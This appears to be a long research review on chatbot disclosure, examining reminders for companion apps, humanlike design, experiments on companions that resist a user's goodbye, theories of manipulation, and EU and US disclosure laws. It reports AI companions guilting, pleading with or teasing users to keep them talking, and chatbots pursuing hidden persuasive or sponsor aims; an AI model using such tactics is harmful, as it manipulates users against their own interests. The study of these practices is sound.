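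Still, none of these experiments tested the situation that worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. The participants were answering a researcher's questions, so they had little reason to fear gossip or judgement. Someone who wants to talk about a shameful secret has far more to fear from a human listener. Frei and Sparzynski (2025) favour better disclosure, but in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* they also warn that knowing a chatbot is artificial can increase trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people. Even if people do confide more in machines than in humans, that would not show that a reminder makes users who already confide in a machine do so more.

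Some users report the sadness that the two researchers describe. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, felt "really sad" about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to turn to, and had this thought without a reminder. Reminders might make such moments more frequent. They might also add nothing to a sadness that comes from the lack of other people, or prompt someone to look for company. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, chatbot users wanted company more than word-game players did after one week and after two, but not at the end. The trial did not test whether they acted on this desire.

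### The argument for better reminders

People who support reminders often accept that users know they are talking to a machine. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on more than a year of research, including interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support. These users were not confused about what chatbots are, and Oduro concludes that notices that a chatbot is not human are not the most effective way to reduce isolation or harm. Her first recommendation is to restrict designs that encourage dependence.

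But she also wants companies to replace one-time notices with regular, more detailed reminders that explain the system's limits, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. In her view, chatbots can "reinforce detachment from reality, mimic intimacy, or escalate distress" in users of any age, and a user who knows that a chatbot is artificial may still not recognise that this is happening.

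Frei and Sparzynski argue that what people know does not always determine how they feel. Since the 1960s, researchers have observed that people attribute emotions to simple conversational programs even when they know they are talking to a program, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after one of the first such programs. Similarly, the neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion (2025) writes in *Why we need safeguards for emotionally responsive AI* that people show measurable physiological responses to videos of computer-generated figures that look sad or afraid. Frei and Sparzynski therefore want AI companions to tell users that they have no consciousness, cannot feel emotions and cannot return a user's empathy, because advertisements for companions often suggest otherwise.

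This argument is stronger than one that assumes users are confused, but the same observations count against it. If people respond to emotional cues despite knowing that they are artificial, a reminder may not stop the response. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other (2026)*, a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, attributes the feeling of a mutual relationship to three things: the chatbot responds to what the user has just said, it carries on from earlier conversations, and it seems to be someone. A reminder can challenge only the last, because the chatbot will still answer at once and remember that the user argued with a parent yesterday.

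The two sides disagree most directly about timing. Oduro wants disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges, and Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when to pause reminders, and she and Campos-Castillo think reminders are riskiest when a lonely user is looking for support. Both sides could be right, since a reminder during a painful conversation is probably the most relevant to dependence and the most likely to hurt.

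None of these proposals centres on disclosing intent. A user may know that her companion is a machine without knowing that the company that owns it has designed it to keep her talking, for example by making her feel guilty when she says goodbye. Telling her this would give her a reason to read the companion's affection differently. In the political experiments, people resisted a chatbot more after learning its aim but not after learning that it was an AI. It is unknown whether people would respond to a companion's affection in the same way, and learning that a trusted companion has a commercial purpose could be more painful than a reminder that it is a machine.

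### A trial of repeated reminders

As of early December 2026, there was no known randomised trial of repeated reminders among users of companion chatbots. The closest evidence comes from the experiment on sycophancy labels, in which the AI-only banner had no detectable effect. But each participant had only one conversation, with a chatbot they were not attached to.

A useful trial would recruit people who already talk to a companion chatbot on most days, because few newcomers form a bond. It would need at least five groups. The first would get no messages. The second would get a neutral interruption stating only how long they had been chatting, to test whether any benefit came from the pause alone. The others would get a reminder that the companion is not human, a reminder that it is not human and cannot feel, or a statement of what its owner designed it to do.

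The messages should appear after a set amount of total use in a day, perhaps 30 minutes. If only unbroken use counted, a three-hour interval would miss anyone who chats often but briefly.

A study could test timing by having the software choose at random whether to show a message immediately or wait for a lighter moment when one falls due during an emotional conversation. A short question about mood ten minutes later would measure immediate distress. The group without messages should get the same question at the points where a message would have appeared, since people in a painful conversation are likely to be upset anyway.

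After three months, the researchers would compare emotional dependence, time spent with other people and how much users confided. With about 700 people per group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between any two groups. If the reminder that the companion is not human did no better than the neutral interruption, lawmakers could require breaks and drop the reminder. If the reminder increased both confiding and dependence, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's main fear would be justified.

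The trial could not settle whether reminders contribute to suicide. Even if nobody in a group of 700 came to serious harm, the true risk could be as high as about 1 in 230. Leaving out people at risk would make the trial safer, but the dispute is mostly about them. The trial would therefore need to include them, with trained staff who could step in quickly and rules for stopping early.

Evidence on rare harms would have to come from whole platforms. A company could let researchers compare its users in New York with users in other states, before and after the reminders began. But New York's law also requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis lines. Those measures could explain a fall in harm, and could also hide an increase caused by the reminders.

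## Human-like design and the ethics of disclosed influence

Users who are told that their AI companion is a machine read this during a conversation that feels like one with a person. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) describes this conflict after an audit of six popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. One of the two researchers sent each chatbot the same ten prompts. When a prompt mentioned loneliness, Claude replied with phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "you matter". An "AI" label doesn't contradict such a reply, and a user who believes the label can still feel that something cares about her.

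Bhat and Long use "emotional plausibility" for the illusion of being understood and "emotional truth" for the user's recognition that the system feels nothing. People can experience both at once. In research that Bhat and Long cite, middle-school pupils called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial.

The audit records one researcher's reading of the interfaces and does not measure what users believed. Bhat and Long's objection to the common animation that reveals a reply phrase by phrase also seems overstated. They say that the full reply usually exists almost at once and that the delay suggests thought, but language models produce text piece by piece, and many chatbots display each piece as it arrives.

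### Social responses to known machines

People responded socially to computers long before chatbots were fluent. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) recounts experiments that Nass, Steuer and Tauber published in 1994. Participants were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and readily saw them as agents, even though they knew they were dealing with machines.

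Akbulut and colleagues explain this with a theory by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007). People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they use that knowledge to interpret anything that behaves in a roughly human way. They do this more when they want to predict how something will behave, and when they lack company. Kim and Sundar (2012) describe the process as mindless, meaning it happens without deliberate thought. If so, knowing that a chatbot is a machine only corrects an impression the user has already formed, and may not correct it fully.

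Language may make the impression especially hard to correct. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke cites research in which babies who could not yet talk treated communication as a sign of an agent, often more readily than physical resemblance to one. She also describes an experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes. All but one participant described the shapes as characters who fought, chased or tried to escape.

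Later research suggests that the response is less uniform than this. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), whom Akbulut and colleagues also cite, argue that people behave more or less socially depending on the cues a particular technology gives. If so, designers have considerable control over the response, and might weaken it by removing a chatbot's name or warm tone. Those changes would achieve little if every computer set off the same social response.

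Users' actual beliefs are harder to establish. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, mostly about everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew it was an AI, yet 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious. When the researchers asked participants to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The ratings therefore probably overstate how many people had thought of the chatbot as conscious before the researchers asked.

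Some users, however, do believe that their AI companions are sentient. Claypool (2023), in *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, notes that Replika received messages from such users almost every day. An identity disclosure would not correct this belief, because a user can accept that her companion is an AI and still think it suffers.

### Experiments that vary human-like cues

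In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied how human the chatbot seemed. They told 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States that they were talking to a language model. One version had a robot icon and a neutral, factual style. The most human-like version had a human icon and a local first name. It used slang and emojis, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions.

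Participants rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). They also wrote more to it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they did not rate it as significantly more competent or intelligent. In a game with real money at stake, each participant decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The amounts were almost identical for the two versions, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

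The average may hide differences between countries. Human-like cues increased self-reported trust among Brazilians, while a version with only the human-like appearance and style reduced it among Japanese participants. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risks depend on culture. The evidence is thin, since each version had only about 100 participants per country. The researchers also made 108 estimates, comparing three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five would be significant at the usual threshold by chance alone.

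Entrusting points to a chatbot also differs from believing its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. A chatbot with either a warm or a neutral style suggested an answer to each question, and three of its six answers were wrong. Participants could look things up elsewhere. They agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's.

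This looks like over-reliance caused by a cue unrelated to accuracy. The experiment was small, with about 300 wrong answers shown in each style, and participants earned £0.10 per question whether or not they were right, so they had little reason to check. People who cared about the answer might rely less on tone. The finding does not contradict the result on trust, because a user can find a mistake harder to reject when it is made in a friendly tone without thinking the chatbot is more capable.

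A 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, cited by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on average across a mixture of outcomes, including rapport, trust and behaviour. The effect varied with the cue and the task. A small effect can still matter in practice. In the freight calls, "well" and "um" offset the drop in responses caused by disclosure. Longer use can also have effects that a four-minute chat would miss. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports month-long trials in which a model with relationship-seeking behaviour made users more attached, although they did not find it more helpful.

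### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps use human-like cues to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Users can leave an app without saying goodbye, but across three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer ones. The company can use a farewell to identify exactly when a user is about to leave.

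The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers then judged the companion's reply manipulative if it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described holding them back.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

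To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which they knew was an AI. Participants then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies adapted from the audit, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time spent |
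|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs her | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Complains that she is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer before she goes | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Describes grabbing her by the arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The researchers describe the largest increase as 14-fold, which is correct, but the baseline was only a quarter of a message. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Some of that extra time is unavoidable, because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to ask for it. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may have had no pressing reason to leave.

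In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change how enjoyable people expected further conversation to be, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. In about 75% of these, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again that evening.

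Everyone in these experiments knew that Jessie was an AI, so knowing this is not enough to make such tactics fail. The experiments can't show whether it weakens them, because no group believed Jessie was a person. They also did not test an intent disclosure.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests that a companion that pleads triggers people's urge to look after anyone who seems distressed. A user who wants to leave then has to give up a source of comfort and abandon something that appears to need her. De Freitas's own data give this explanation little support so far. The reply in which the chatbot, Jessie, said it needed the user had the smallest effect of the five, and guilt did not explain why participants stayed. But participants in a 15-minute study have no bond with the chatbot, and De Freitas predicts that pleading will work better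 on people who do.

### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about whether influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that it does. They define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Once she sees the influence, she can weigh it like any other consideration or reject it. On this view, a disclosure largely removes the wrong if she understands it and remembers it when she makes the decision.

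Robert Noggle argues instead that manipulation works by leading people into mistakes. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much weight given to a consideration. Suppose a man tells his sister to go on holiday and not worry about him being alone at Christmas. He hides nothing, and she knows what he is doing. She may cancel the holiday anyway, out of guilt she does not think she should feel. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation. Anyone who thinks manipulation must be hidden has to call it something else, such as pressure, and explain separately why it is wrong.

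Noggle's account has its own difficulty because it needs a standard for which emotions fit which situations. Guilt is sometimes appropriate, for example if the brother really is ill, and appealing to it then gives an honest reason.

Chatbots also raise the question of whose intention matters. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the manipulative goodbyes came from developers' instructions, from training or from something else. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and some may have wanted a possessive one. A model trained to keep people talking could also learn to plead without anyone asking it to. The computer scientist Micah Carroll and his colleagues address this by separating incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They propose to call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change people intentionally and covertly. An auditor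 can then judge the system's behaviour without finding a person who planned it. Their definition still requires covertness, so a system that influenced people openly would not meet it, whatever harm it did.

### A companion that begs openly

Imagine a companion app that starts every conversation with an honest notice that the company earns more when people stay longer and has designed the companion to keep them talking. At eleven o'clock, the user says she has to sleep. The companion begs her not to go, saying it will be lonely without her. She stays for another twenty minutes.

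If influence is wrong because it is hidden, the notice removes most of the problem. The company has disclosed its purpose, but the companion still claims to be lonely, which it almost certainly isn't. The company could fix this by adding that the companion has no feelings and will plead when people try to leave. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden would then not count the pleading as manipulation, provided the user had understood the notice and still remembered it when the companion pleaded.

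On Noggle's account, it matters why she stayed. If she felt guilty about leaving something she knew could not be lonely, the plea worked through an emotion that did not fit the facts, and the notice does not change that. If she enjoyed the scene as people enjoy a sad film, knowing that nobody has died, she made no mistake.

The farewell experiments suggest that people don't usually stay because they are enjoying the conversation, since the manipulative replies did not increase enjoyment. But the most effective reply worked by making users curious, and staying out of curiosity is harder to call a mistake. Novelists also use curiosity when they end a chapter on a cliffhanger, though they have written the next chapter, while a chatbot that hints at one more thing to say may have nothing in particular to add until the user asks. Disclosing that the company profits from longer conversations would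 not tell users this about the hint.

Noggle's account seems to handle the example better. The complete notice makes the app honest, but the company still profits from guilt it has no good reason to provoke. Disclosure still has some value, because a user who knows what the plea is for may be less likely to give in to it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment, disclosing a campaign chatbot's aim halved its influence. If users who had read the full notice left as promptly as those who received a plain goodbye, there would be little left to object to. How far disclosure excuses the influence therefore depends partly on how much of it remains.

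Whether a user has consented to disclosed influence also depends on what else she can choose. If she can turn off a companion's pleading and keep the companion, but leaves the pleading on, she has meaningfully consented to it. If she can escape the pleading only by giving up the companion, the notice tells her about something she may be unable to avoid. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, and less only than losing a pet. A notice that appears after a user has become this attached comes when it is hardest for her to leave.

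### Arguments for and against limiting human-like cues

People who want to restrict human-like design argue that it is a choice companies make. Claypool notes that companies already pay workers to reduce the toxic and biased text that models learn from their training data. They could put the same effort into reducing displays of emotion and opinion, which come from the same data. Instead, he argues, many companies make their chatbots more human-like because users then like and trust them more, which helps sell things. Bhat and Long add that people learn what a system is from its interface, so a design that suggests the system cares about them misleads them even if the fine print is accurate.

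A general ban on human-like cues would be hard to write. Akbulut and colleagues explain that developers add some cues deliberately, such as a name or a voice, while others appear because models learn from human writing. Fluent language is itself a cue. The features that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants mentioned most, such as a natural flow and an understanding of their perspective, are also much of what makes a chatbot useful. A law against names and emojis would leave those features in place, and extending it to cover them would make chatbots worse.

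Many people also want human-like chatbots. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76% said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just used. In a review of 22 studies on the ethics of human-like design, Ferrario and colleagues report arguments that it can support users' autonomy and wellbeing, for example among people who find formal interfaces intimidating. De Freitas summarises experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than a task-based assistant did and about as much as a conversation with a human stranger. The relief was temporary and came mainly from feeling heard. If a warm manner makes users feel heard, removing it would take comfort from adults who have chosen to talk to a chatbot and know that it is one.

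Yun and colleagues, who ran the month-long companion study, defend this kind of choice. They argue that people can know that a chatbot is engineered and still engage with it as if it were human, and that constant reminders are unnecessary if users can inspect its goals, memory and limits whenever they want. They call this "translucent design". But it helps only people who ask, and few of Tang and colleagues' participants opened the explanation behind the "Sponsored" button.

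Schimmelpfennig and colleagues use their results to argue against blanket restrictions. All four did the research at Google, which sells such systems, although this does not make the data wrong. A more important limitation is that their participants chatted briefly about harmless subjects. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to medical advice, financial guidance or emotional support, the uses that worry critics most.

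A narrower rule could avoid much of this dispute. De Freitas suggests that designers keep companions available, validating and empathetic but remove simulated distress, appeals to guilt and language about restraining users. This would preserve most of the comfort. However, his list omits hints about something the user will miss, because they work through curiosity rather than the urge to care for someone. These hints were the most effective tactic in his experiment.

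A rule could require companions to accept a user's goodbye unless there are signs that the user is in danger. This would cover every tactic used at that moment, so lawmakers would not need to define manipulation or decide which emotions are appropriate. Auditors could test compliance by sending goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Flourish shows that a company can build such a companion. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate of manipulative replies was probably below 1.5%. The rule would not cover tactics used earlier in the conversation, and companies might move their tactics there.

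### Who bears the burden

Relying on disclosure leaves users to protect themselves. Reinecke argues that developers should bear much of this responsibility, because their design choices determine how human a system seems and people find it so hard not to respond to human-like systems. She doubts that a disclaimer saying the system can make mistakes is enough. Ferrario and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which companies gain from engagement while users and institutions may bear the harm.

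Resisting manipulation also takes users more effort than removing it takes a company. A company can remove a manipulative goodbye once, but a user who says goodbye every night to a companion that behaved like the average in the audit would have to resist about 137 manipulative replies a year, many of them when she was tired. Some users would also find this harder than others. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some always checked and others never did. If people treat notices the same way, a warning about a companion will help the users who trust it most the least.

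Disclosure leaves the burden with users, but it lets each person decide what they want from a companion. A design limit applies to everyone, including adults who enjoy a clingy fictional character without being harmed by it. Disclosure could also push companies to change, if users left the apps whose tactics they disliked.

De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment suggests that this discipline would work against only some tactics. They showed each of 1,137 people one of the replies from a fictional app and asked, among other things, whether they would consider abandoning it. Willingness to leave averaged 46 on a 100-point scale after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the reply about grabbing the user's arm, 70 after the one about needing her, and 43 after the hint about one more thing to say. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at detecting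 this last tactic. When asked, participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to leave. A company that responded only to users' objections would therefore drop the crudest replies and keep the one that holds people longest.

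## What laws and companies require to be disclosed

Most laws on chatbot disclosure require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Advertising rules require ads to identify their sponsor, and some newer laws restrict the design of companion chatbots. Few rules require a company to disclose what it has instructed a chatbot to achieve, although that disclosure worked best in the political experiments.

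### Identity

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Providers can omit the notice if it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are interacting with an AI system.

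The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the Commission, the duty is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust.

The Commission says the exception for obvious cases applies only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. Knowing that chatbots exist is not enough. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot probably wouldn't have qualified either, although nearly everyone recognised it as an AI without a notice. The rule therefore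 makes companies notify many people who already know they are dealing with an AI in order to inform the few who don't.

Providers can choose the form of the notice, but they can't rely on a sentence in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, the word "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with children, financial or health advice, and AI companions. It also wants chatbots to disclose what they are whenever someone asks.

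The Commission says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should disclose whom they are acting for, in addition to disclosing that they are artificial. A landlord's agent would have to name the landlord, but would not have to reveal that he had told it to rush tenants into signing. Article 50 itself does not mention disclosing whom an agent acts for, so a company could contest that requirement.

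Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act covers only systems that interact directly with people. The Commission excludes text auto-completion, so the biased writing assistants that shifted people's views would need no notice. Telling people they were using AI would probably not have helped, since even warning them about the bias did not.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies Article 50 covers AI-generated content but not the chatbot duty. The final version, announced on 10 June in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), helps companies mark such content so that software can detect it, and label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, chatbot providers can decide how to inform users. They risk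 fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if they fail to inform them.

The experiments support telling people that they are dealing with a machine when they could mistake it for a human and have little other information, as in sales calls. They give little reason to expect this disclosure to make a chatbot less persuasive to people who already know it is a chatbot.

California's 2018 bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. A company or campaign avoids liability by clearly disclosing that it is using a bot. It does not have to disclose what the bot is for, even though the law covers only bots used for these purposes. A campaign could comply with a notice like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's shorter card, which left persuasion unchanged.

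### Sponsors

European law requires much more disclosure for political advertisements. Regulation (EU) 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Each advertisement must carry a prominent label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. A further notice must state how much was spent and where the money came from. If an online advertisement was targeted using personal data, people must also be told which groups it was aimed at, which kinds of data were used and whether AI was involved.

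The European Union's regulation also requires sponsors to declare when an advertisement is political and makes them responsible for the accuracy of what they declare. If a publisher cannot promptly correct missing or wrong information, it must withdraw the advertisement. Publishers must keep the notices for seven years, and journalists, approved researchers and civil society groups can ask for the underlying records. On 12 October 2026, the Commission launched a pilot version of a public archive of online political advertisements.

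Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. Its rules on labels and targeting do not mention them. However, it defines political advertising as spreading certain messages "by any means" and covers messages designed to influence legislation as well as votes, so a court might apply it to a chatbot that a party pays for. The label would then be a partial intent disclosure, because the words "political advertisement" suggest that someone wants to change the reader's mind, but it would not reveal the chatbot's instructions.

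Nobody seems to have tested such a label on a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all participants that a campaign was behind their chatbot, and it still persuaded those who saw no further notice. Naming the sponsor may therefore do little unless the notice also explains what the sponsor wants the chatbot to do.

Rules on commercial advertising are older and looser. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) notes that many countries require advertisers to disclose advertising, but the disclosure need not be prominent. Advertisements that imitate articles work better when readers don't recognise them, so some publishers print the disclosure in small or pale type. Chatbots can similarly blend advertisements into their answers.

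EU consumer law comes closer to requiring an intent disclosure. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers if it doesn't identify the commercial intent of a practice, the intent isn't clear from the context, and the omission is likely to change what people buy. This could cover a general assistant that takes money for recommendations. Customers may not know that a bookshop's chatbot has instructions to favour particular titles, even if the shop could argue that everyone knows it wants to sell books. Favouring particular titles was the hidden aim in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

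That experiment gives sponsorship labels only weak support, because they did not significantly reduce the share of readers who picked a sponsored book.

### Company promises

When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised restrictions as well as labels. It said it would keep ads separate from answers and not let advertisers influence the answers. It also said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

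The promise about the answers probably protects users more than the label does, since the bookshop chatbot's influence came mainly from its instructions to persuade. But users can see a label, while an outsider would have to compare many answers to check the promise.

Some rivals have kept advertisements out of their assistants. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, including sponsored links and paid product placement in answers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, although Google was already showing them alongside AI answers in its search engine. Companies can reverse these decisions, which also cover only their own apps. A shop that builds a chatbot on one of their models can still have it promote products.

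Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, including in chatbots that other businesses build. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, a business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should have no hidden agenda. Anthropic writes that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models must not steer users to serve the models' own agenda, for example by concealing relevant facts.

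These rules limit deception, but they do not require a chatbot to disclose the aims of the business that deploys it. An agenda "of their own" also might not cover one supplied by a customer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's covert campaign chatbot, for example, ran on an OpenAI model.

The experiments support rules against hidden agendas if models follow them. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, one OpenAI model almost never promoted a hidden goal. Requiring AI systems to admit they are AI when asked is worthwhile for honesty's sake, but it would probably not make them much less persuasive.

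### Reminders and design limits for companion chatbots

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The law requires operators to tell users that they are "not communicating with a human" when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025).

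Laws in three western states followed. The table compares them with New York's, using the provisions covered in Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*.

| State | In force from | AI notice for all users | Reminders for minors | Limits on techniques that prolong use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | At the start and every three hours | Same as for adults | None in the 2025 law |
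| California (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours, with advice to take a break | None |
| Oregon (SB 1546) | 1 January 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human | Every three hours, with advice to take a break | Some, for minors |
| Washington (HB 2225) | 1 January 2027 | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour | Many, for minors |

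The states also differ on when they treat a user as a minor. California's reminders apply only if the operator knows the user's age. In Oregon, it is enough that the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor, and Washington also includes chatbots directed at minors.

Many more states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by the middle of the year but lists only eleven: California and New York, which passed theirs in 2025, and Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. All eleven require some reminders, but four, including California and Oregon, require the three-hour reminders only for minors.

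These laws define companion chatbots differently. California and Washington define them by capability, so a general-purpose chatbot that can sustain a relationship may count. Oregon defines them by what they do, such as remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. Most of the laws exempt customer service and shopping tools, so they usually would not require a notice for a shopping assistant that secretly favours a sponsor.

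Oregon and Washington also regulate what a companion does to keep minors talking. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains that Oregon mainly targets rewards that prolong use and prohibits messages to minors that simulate emotional dependence. Washington's longer list includes excessive praise, imitating a romantic relationship, discouraging breaks, encouraging isolation from family, and prompting a child to spend money on the relationship. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human.

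Some of these terms are vague. Washington does not define "excessive praise", and its rule against encouraging minors to keep things from "trusted adults" could be hard to apply when a child describes abuse at home. Specific behaviour would be easier for a regulator to check. The rule against discouraging breaks would presumably cover a companion that complains when a child says goodbye. It is less clear whether the rule covers a companion hinting that it has one more thing to say, which was the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

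In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services. Companies offering emotional companionship would have to remind users that they were talking to an AI and prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to provide an easy way to leave and not obstruct users who wanted to go.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of adults or children, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An AI companion that delays someone's bedtime by a minute would be very unlikely to meet that threshold. The European Commission notes that complying with Article 50's disclosure rules does not make a system lawful, so a company could not escape the ban by adding an honest notice.

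The experiments support limits on design better than they support reminders. No experiment has tested repeated reminders on companion users, but manipulative goodbyes kept people from leaving as soon even though they knew the companion was an AI. Those participants were adults, but the limits in Oregon and Washington protect only minors. MultiState reports that some other states apply their restrictions to all users, which avoids the need to check ages.

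Courts may strike down some of these laws. According to Nelson Mullins, a December 2025 executive order directed the US Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on free speech grounds. Private lawsuits may matter more in the meantime. Users can sue under the California and Oregon laws for $1,000 per violation. Washington sets no fixed sum, but Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that courts there can triple the actual damages.

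### A binding intent disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions to the identity notice, using the regulation on political advertising as a model. They want the disclosure to be binding and auditable, because a voluntary one would put honest campaigns at a disadvantage.

The experiments support this proposal for political persuasion, but the evidence is weaker for shopping, and the proposal is untested for AI companions. The effect could also be smaller in practice, because a campaign under a binding rule would have no reason to tell its chatbot to hide its aim, so its card would not have to disclose such an instruction.

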